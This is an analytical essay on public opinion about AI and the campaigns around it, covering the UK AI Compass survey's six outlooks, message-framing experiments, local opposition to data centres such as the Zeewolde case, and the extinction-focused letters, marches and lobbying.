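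National character is another possible explanation for differences in what people fear. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) examines whether Europeans' fears of AI are related to uncertainty avoidance, which is how uncomfortable people in a country are with unpredictable situations. Even if uncertainty avoidance helps explain differences within Europe, it can't explain the widest contrast in the seven-country survey, between Britain and China, because both score low on the best-known index, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

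Research on religion is mixed. In work that Palm and colleagues review, strongly religious Polish students were more fearful of AI than other students, but another study found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Films probably explain little of the difference between nations, since American viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. Fiction is still a popular explanation because Japanese stories have many friendly robots and Hollywood has the Terminator. News coverage is a more plausible explanation, since North American articles about AI are more negative than articles from China, India and the Middle East.

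Some of the differences may come from how people answer surveys. In some countries people tend to agree with whatever a question states, and in others they avoid the ends of a scale. These habits could distort answers to a question such as whether AI requires regulation. The conjoint results are less vulnerable because respondents choose between two proposals and have no statement to agree with. But careless answers make every preference look smaller. If the true gap between safety and innovation were 12 points and a third of respondents clicked at random, the survey would show a gap of only 8 points. More careless clicking in one country would therefore look like a weaker preference for safety.

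Comparing how people in each country rank a set of risks is less affected by whether they tend to give high or low scores. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) does this for Germany and China, ranking many possible applications of AI by people's ratings. Kahan's scales would be of little help here because he developed them with Americans. He expects that they would work poorly if simply translated for Swedes or Brazilians, who may interpret a question about, say, welfare cheats differently.

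### Six British outlooks

The UK AI Compass, from the research organisation Diffusion, is the most detailed study of these differences within one country. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for it between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The results cover 2,774 of them, because people who declined to give their ethnicity or education received a weight of zero. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) states that philanthropists funded the work and had no say in its findings.

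Diffusion used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on six outlooks.

| Outlook | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | What sets them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | Two-thirds are men, and 58% are excited about AI |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | Want rules and fairly often trust the government |
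| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | Mostly middle class, and 40% would vote Green |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | A quarter can't say if they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | Only 3% trust the government to control AI |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | Two-thirds are over 55, and 40% would vote for Reform UK |

More than 80% of people in each of the first three groups have used AI, yet concern ranges from 27% to 81%. Using AI evidently doesn't determine what people think of it, just as information didn't determine opinion on nanotechnology. Diffusion also reports that the six outlooks predict people's policy views better than age, class or any other single characteristic does. This is partly to be expected, because the outlooks are built from people's concern, excitement and trust, which are already close to opinions on policy.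 Predicting how people vote is a better test, since voting wasn't used to form the groups.

Remote dangers ranked high when people rated fourteen risks. Just over half (51%) were extremely concerned about fake photographs and videos, 36% about privacy and 34% about children's safety. AI taking control of nuclear weapons (32%) and the creation of biological weapons (30%) came next, ahead of the loss of low-paid jobs (29%). People thought the two weapons risks less likely than the loss of privacy or of low-paid jobs, so their concern may reflect how terrible the outcome would be.

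### Voters leaving Labour

Only about 44% of the people who voted Labour in 2024, when the party won power, said they would do so again. Diffusion found that voters leaving Labour were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying, and concluded that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map".

The evidence does not show that worry about AI cost the government votes. Asked which issues mattered most to them, 29% of people chose the cost of living and 23% immigration, while AI was in the low single digits. Someone who thinks the country is going wrong may both abandon the government and expect the worst from AI, without either causing the other. Diffusion itself says that AI is not the only reason for the losses. To show that AI had moved any votes, researchers would have to follow the same voters over time and check whether worry about AI came before the change in their vote, after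 allowing for their general discontent.

Diffusion also proposes that trust decides where worried voters go. Those who still believe the state can act choose the left-wing Greens, and those who don't choose Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Its own figures fit this poorly. Alarmed Populists have almost no trust in the government on AI, yet they divide about evenly, with 28% for the Greens and 25% for Reform. In three of the four regions that Diffusion lists, the pattern runs backwards:

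| Region | No trust at all in the government on AI | Rise in Reform's support since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 points |
| North East | 62% | 14 points |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 points |
| London | 34% | 7 points |

Only London, with low distrust and a small rise, makes the theory look right, and London is unusual in many other ways.

### Matching the message to the audience

If people's values determine which dangers they take seriously, campaigners might do better with a different frame for each audience. Diffusion's survey included a randomised test of two frames about national sovereignty. One group rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. For a second group, the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and for a third, "before China does".

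| Answered "extremely" or "very" important | Neutral | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Would vote Green | 37% | 57% | 34% |
| Would vote Reform | 53% | 57% | 69% |

Mentioning the United States raised the overall figure by 10 points. With roughly 925 people in each group, and allowing for weighting, the 95% interval is about 4 to 16 points. The 2-point rise for China could easily be due to chance.

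Green and Reform supporters responded to different rivals. Green supporters favoured the American wording over the Chinese one by 23 points, while Reform supporters favoured the Chinese wording by 12. The 35-point difference is probably real, with an interval of very roughly 14 to 56. Diffusion also warns that naming the wrong rival "backfires", because mentioning China lowered the figure by 8 points among people who had voted Green in 2024. But only about 55 of those voters can have seen each version, so the fall is very weak evidence of a backfire.

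This is the best evidence that different AI frames suit different voters, but the outcome measured was support for *building* AI. Someone who wants Britain to have powerful AI before China does may well prefer fewer safety rules. A sovereignty frame could therefore attract people to a campaign but turn them against its aims.

Framing AI as a matter of national security has a similar problem. According to Diffusion, mentioning China in a parallel American study made working-class populists keener on investment in AI and free-market voters less keen. In the nanotechnology experiments, emphasising protection from biological weapons made the technology seem more dangerous. Such an effect might suit campaigners who want to raise concern, but not a company that advertises AI as a defence against terrorists.

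Diffusion ran dial tests of five messages and then asked participants to rate how persuasive each one was out of 100. A fairness message, which called it robbery for AI companies to use artists' work without consent or payment, did well with very different groups. It averaged 75, with 84 among Alarmed Populists, 83 among Pragmatic Sceptics and 66 among the Uncertain Middle, who rated no other message higher. Promises of innovation and growth averaged 67 and divided voters by party, scoring 72 among Conservatives and 59 among Greens.

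A warning about losing control of AI got the weakest response on the dial, though Alarmed Populists gave it 77 after they had time to think. One participant objected that you can just pull the plug out. These scores measure how persuasive people found each message, but a message can score well without changing anyone's mind, as the reassurance about safety did in Teneo's British experiment.

Offered a choice, 64% of people wanted to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27% wanted to support business and engineers to drive growth. Majorities of Green (90%), Labour (62%) and Reform voters (55%) chose the first option, while Conservatives were split. Diffusion calls reining in billionaires the only frame it tested that unites Green and Reform voters. But people were choosing between two political positions, so their answers can't show that attacking billionaires would increase support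 for AI rules. Support for stronger AI laws is 85% when billionaires aren't mentioned.

Patriotic framing divided people more. Diffusion's message on workers opened with nostalgic praise for British labour, and it scored 79 among Alarmed Populists and 70 among Hopeful Regulators. In two focus groups made up mostly of professionals, many participants rejected that opening but agreed with the demand for worker protection. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the substance and replacing the patriotic language with references to call centres, hospitals and warehouses. Because most campaign messages are public, a frame that pleases one audience can also reach and annoy another.

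A frame about family may not work best on parents of children under 18. Women were more concerned than men about AI's threat to children (65% to 51%), but parents of children under 18 were no more concerned than everyone else (38% and 41% on a stricter measure). Diffusion suggests that many parents are reassured by seeing their children use AI productively. Older women with grown-up children may be a better audience, and the American message test found older people with adult children especially receptive. Findings on religious people's attitudes are mixed, so it is unclear whether a religious appeal would raise concern or calm it.

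None of this shows that matching a frame to people's values works for AI. A proper test would measure people's values, then randomly give individualists and egalitarians either a frame designed for them or one designed for the other group. It would also measure something campaigners want, such as support for safety rules or petition signatures. If about half of the people supported the rules, researchers would need around 1,570 people to read matched messages and another 1,570 to read mismatched ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference.

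Choosing messengers to suit the audience may be more promising, since people in the nanotechnology experiments sided with experts who seemed to share their values. Among Reform voters, 44% view Elon Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters, so the two groups would probably react quite differently to a warning from him about AI. Nobody in Diffusion's five focus groups could name a person they trusted on AI, and one participant complained that there was no equivalent of Brian Cox, the physicist who presents popular science on British television.

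## Which campaigns have gathered people, and was it the message?

Campaigns against AI data centres have held up building projects worth many billions of dollars, while the largest London march about human extinction drew about a thousand people at most. The two kinds of campaign also differ in what they ask for, whom they ask and how soon they can expect an answer, and any of these could matter more than whether the message is about water bills or extinction.

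The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford argued in *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988) that movements mobilise people best when their framing does three things: names a problem and who is to blame, proposes a remedy, and gives people a reason to act themselves. They argued that people can agree on a problem and its remedy and still not take part. The table applies these three tasks to the main campaigns on AI, including PauseAI, which wants to halt work on the most powerful systems, and Pull The Plug, a newer British group.

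| Campaign | Problem | Remedy | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local groups against data centres | A company wants our water and electricity, and officials dealt with it in secret | Refuse permission, or pause all new sites | The council votes soon, and other towns have won |
| Open letters of 2023 | Companies are racing to build AI that nobody can control | A six-month pause in one letter, nothing specific in the other | Little beyond adding a name |
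| PauseAI | The next generation of AI could kill everyone | An international treaty to pause it | Company heads already admit the danger, so pressure might work |
| Pull The Plug | A few technology companies control AI | Binding citizens' assemblies and regulation | Ordinary people know best what they want from AI |
| Parents of children harmed by chatbots | Companies gave children an unsafe product | Safety duties and a right to sue | Other children are still at risk |
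| Writers, actors and artists | Companies copy our work, then use the copies to replace us | Consent, payment and limits in contracts | A strike can stop production |

The campaigns differ most in the last column. A resident who hears that the council will vote on Tuesday knows what to do and when, whereas someone who signs an open letter is usually asked to do nothing more. But hindsight can easily distort a table like this, because the same reason to act looks more convincing after a campaign wins than after it loses.

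### The campaigns against data centres

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed building an AI data centre near them, including 48% who strongly opposed it. When asked the same question about a nuclear power plant, 53% were opposed. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centres' use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers, so the majority were objecting to the data centres rather than to AI. Majorities in both parties were opposed, though strong opposition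 was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

Many people have taken action against data centers, which takes more effort than opposing a hypothetical one in a survey. According to Waging Nonviolence, more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium after residents sent the council more than 96,000 emails. The New York State Assembly has passed a bill that could create the first statewide moratorium. Farmers in central Oregon drove their tractors to city hall in protest.

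According to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). This total combines projects that will never be built with those that are only running late. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them.

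### How a Dutch town stopped Meta

One of the clearest victories came in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Waging Nonviolence describes how it happened.

1. In February 2021, Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of farmland outside the town. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town itself.
2. Officials had been negotiating for two years and had kept Meta's name out of the public record, which angered residents as much as the size of the project did. Opponents put up posters and organised a petition. A few days before the council voted, 20 activists from the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion occupied the public hall of the council building.
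3. The council approved the project anyway, in December 2021.
4. Opponents had also been lobbying in The Hague, because the state owned part of the land. Within months, the government imposed a moratorium on new data centres of this size, and the Senate blocked the sale of the state's land.
5. Local elections gave control of the council to Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that opposed the data centre.
6. Meta abandoned the project in July 2022. The Netherlands later restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites.

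The campaigners seem to have made much the same case when they lost in December as when they won the following year. In between, they had an election and a second set of politicians who could say no. The message still mattered, since voters had to care enough about a data centre to change their council over it. But if the company had bought all its land from farmers, or if the election had been three years away, the same message might well have failed.

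Ireland shows what can happen when such openings close. In 2018, Apple gave up a $1 billion data centre in Athenry after objectors took the case to the Supreme Court. The government responded with legislation under which large applications bypassed local councils. Campaigners built a coalition around a bill for a national moratorium, but it was the grid operator that stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021, because it feared blackouts. That pause lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity last year, up from 5% a decade ago. Environmental groups are now suing to overturn the new rules.

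Waging Nonviolence concludes that the Dutch victory lasted because campaigners had won over a parliament, whereas nobody had voted for the Irish pause. That is plausible, but the countries also differ in other ways, such as how heavily the Irish economy depends on American technology companies. A reader from West Virginia objected to the article's claim that anyone can win, writing that a 2025 state law had taken decisions about data centres away from councils and counties. People there are still protesting, but they can no longer win at the local level, where it was easiest.

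The article comes from people who work for Social Change Lab and for a fund that pays for these campaigns, and most of its cases are victories. Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid that kind of selection in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012). They started with American communities that faced risky energy projects, whether or not anybody had protested, and found very little opposition overall. Data centres may also meet little opposition overall, and a count of blocked projects would miss this because it leaves out the towns where nobody objected.

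### Letters and statements about extinction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, though none of them had signed the letter. The letter asked them to stop work, whereas they could agree to the statement and carry on as before.

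An October 2025 statement again proposed a specific remedy. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be built safely, and strong public support. The statement mixed frames, warning of economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as well as extinction. More than 130,000 people have since signed it.

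Before an AI summit in India, PauseAI ran a petition that had collected 1,000 signatures across several countries by 12 February 2026 (PauseAI, 2026). The 2025 statement gathered over a hundred times as many. Both warned of dangers from advanced AI, so the framing can't explain much of the difference. The 2025 statement had Nobel laureates and celebrities to launch it, plenty of news coverage and more time.

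In July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of AI companies eventually signed, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The signatures are striking evidence of what people in the industry think, but they don't show that a warning of extinction mobilises anyone else.

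### Three marches in London

According to PauseAI's director, the group's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Three marches in 2026 were much larger.

| Date | Organisers | Main concern | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI, Pull The Plug and others | Extinction and present harms | About 300 |
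| 21 November | PauseAI | Losing control of advanced AI | Between several hundred and 1,000 |
| 5 December | Pull The Plug, with more than 30 partners | Present harms | Hundreds |

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of any of these crowds. For February, PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people, and *One year of PauseAI UK* gives around 300. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". For November, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Venezuelan newspaper Ciudad CCS, gives nearly 1,000, but *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives only "hundreds".

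The Italian news agency LaPresse also reports "hundreds" at the December march in *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Pull The Plug organised the march with partners including Extinction Rebellion, Amnesty International UK and Black Lives Matter UK, though some coverage, such as Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), presents it as Extinction Rebellion's.

The November and December marches are unusually easy to compare because they took place two weeks apart and both went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. In November, people carried signs such as "The stupidest way to die" and asked for an international treaty. The invitation to the December march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction. By the press's rough estimates,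 the December march was not clearly larger, despite its many partners. It should have been if campaigning on present harms drew far more people.

This is only one pair of marches, and PauseAI had a head start. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to its campaign within days of the September warnings. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, had offered no remedy, but PauseAI had one ready. But signing up is easy. If at least 20,000 people signed up and all the November marchers were among them, at most one in twenty of those who signed up marched.

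PauseAI has also tried to persuade people that they can win. Its usual demand is a treaty, but in February it asked only that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause in principle, if everyone else paused too. It told potential marchers that two of the company heads had already acknowledged the dangers, so it "shouldn't take too long to get the next win!" Marchers in San Francisco made a similar demand that July. The novelist Robin Sloan went because the demand was so precise, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). For at least one marcher, the remedy mattered more than how the danger was described.

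### Persuading legislators instead

ControlAI, which also warns of extinction, concentrates on politicians. By its own count, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign, and more than 110 have done so. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, so ControlAI could not expect the same success with lawmakers in general.

Public pressure seems to have played only a small part. An outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, found that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which won over an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentarians. That is less than a tenth of all those won over, so the meetings must explain most of the rest. In March 2026, MPs from several parties tabled an amendment to a government bill. According to the evaluation, this was the first time Parliament had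 considered binding powers framed around catastrophic risk from AI. Tabling an amendment is an early step, though, and most amendments without government support fail.

Coxon's warning may have reached American senators in a similar way. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites anonymous sources who told the news site Semafor that senators from both parties were drafting an AI safety bill largely because of his resignation. One of them was the Republican Ted Cruz, an advocate of beating China in the AI race, who now called the risk "scary as hell". If the sources are right, the extinction frame prompted a few senators to act within two days.

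### Parents, artists and unions

Campaigns about children and chatbots have won changes without drawing large crowds. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. Other families also sued, and in September 2025 several parents testified in the US Senate. A month later, California passed a law that requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people who are harmed sue the companies. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

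The parents had a strong frame, with a named victim and a company to blame. They could also sue, and courts must respond to a lawsuit however few people file it. State laws like California's depend on Congress allowing states to pass them, and campaigners have defended states' freedom to do so by citing several harms together. *Stop Congress from deregulating AI* warns of "creepy chatbots", untested robotaxis and surveillance, and adds that a federal ban on state AI laws might also stop local governments from restricting data centres. It credits public pressure for the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove such a ban from a budget bill, but many state officials also opposed the ban, so public pressure was not the only influence.

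Hollywood writers won some of the firmest limits on AI. About 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios may not treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. Actors, who also went on strike that year, won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them when using digital copies of them. Pay and income from streaming were central to both strikes, so warnings about AI can't have been the only reason people stayed on strike.

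British musicians, authors and illustrators have a similar complaint but have won less. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how artists went from mocking AI images on social media to organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government resisted each time, and the final law only required ministers to report on the matter. Studios can't make a series without writers, but an illustrator who refuses to work hurts only themselves. This difference in bargaining power probably explains more of the gap in what the two groups won than how well they described the problem.

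### Message or opportunity?

Political scientists use the term political opportunity for features of a situation that make collective action more likely to succeed. Peter Eisinger introduced the idea in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1973), which found that people protested most where local government was neither fully open nor fully closed to them. Data centre disputes often fit that description. Officials may have negotiated in secret, but they still have to hold a public vote, so opponents have a deadline, a visible adversary and a realistic chance of winning.

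It is hard to tell from participant counts whether the message or the opportunity to act drew people in, because the counts measure different things. Sending an email takes far less time than joining a march, and one person can send several. At one point, ControlAI's supporters had sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British politicians, but these came from only about 30,000 people. Seattle's 96,000 emails may also have come from far fewer residents.

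The number of messages per politician is a more useful comparison than the total. Seattle's council has nine members, so the emails came to at least 10,000 per member. ControlAI's extinction campaign now counts over 195,000 messages, twice as many as the Seattle campaign, but shared among the roughly 1,200 members of Congress and the House of Commons, that is about 160 each. A modest number of people can put much more pressure on each politician when the decision is local.

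Gallup's survey also suggests that the environmental message isn't essential. Among Americans who don't worry about the environment, 52% still opposed a local data centre, compared with 78% of those who do, so environmental concern evidently adds to opposition. The best evidence for the message is Social Change Lab's trial, in which environmental harm ranked first even though every participant saw the same petition about AI in general.

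Timing can also greatly affect how far similar warnings spread. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more willing to listen by September. A post can also spread because it is already spreading, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Hearing a claim everywhere makes it seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

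The three messages differed more than Lichtenberg implies. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon wrote openly about everyone dying, but also had the support of colleagues still at Anthropic and posted soon after the Hugging Face incident. Coxon's blunter wording may have helped, but there are too many other differences to tell how much.

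Opportunity probably explains more of the data centre campaigns' success than the frame does. The two are hard to separate, because a data centre involves both a harm that people can picture and a decision that they can influence. Extinction campaigners can create some of the same conditions. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to test their models before release and keep the means to shut them down. 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans telephone their representatives, offers a script based on material from ControlAI, so callers can ask a named politician to support a specific bill.

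### From a local harm to rules for advanced AI

Campaigners who want strict rules for advanced AI hope that people who join over a local harm will go on to support those rules. There are a few signs that some do. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), published by the left-wing newspaper Socialist Worker, reports that 35 people fighting a data centre near Great Torrington in Devon travelled to London by coach for the December march, a national protest for AI regulation. But those whom Royle quotes talked about water, billionaires and the lack of consultation, not advanced AI. Hundreds of people had attended the local meetings, so most of them did not make the trip.

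Organisers more readily combine different concerns about AI. Pull The Plug says it was founded over AI's effects on industries, communities and the environment (*About Us*). But when one of its activists interrupted an AI event in London in September, she spoke first of people's fear that AI had a 10% chance of wiping everyone out, then of their fear that data centres were causing drought (Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*). The groups behind the February march jointly asked the British government for citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research (MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt*, 2026). PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers that they disagreed about a lot but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down" (Transformer's *'Scream if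 you want to move slower!'*).

Environmental organisations are building similar links. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, analysed eight reports and interviewed nine people who work on AI for such groups. The reports connected campaigns on digital rights, energy and the climate through the idea of justice. The interviewees wanted practical compromises with their allies and did not expect to agree on everything. Low studied professional campaigners, who may be much more willing to combine causes than people with a local concern, such as a farmer worried about a well.

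Public opinion gives less reason to expect opposition to data centres to spread to AI in general. Annenberg's respondents grew more opposed to local data centres during 2026 but no more pessimistic about AI in general. The few who became active may still have changed their minds about AI, since they spend time with people who talk about it. Nobody seems to have surveyed members of local groups over time.

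Lois Gibbs set a hopeful precedent for moving from a local campaign to a national one. She began campaigning in 1978 because Love Canal, her neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, stood on buried chemical waste, and she later founded a national organisation to help other communities. But both of her campaigns were about toxic waste. A dispute over a data centre can end as soon as the local problem is gone. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that Google planned to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day for cooling, Waging Nonviolence reports. Google made the project smaller, gave up water cooling and went ahead. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, officials dropped a data centre and moved on to plans for a public park. Residents who had only wanted to stop the building then had no reason to keep meeting.
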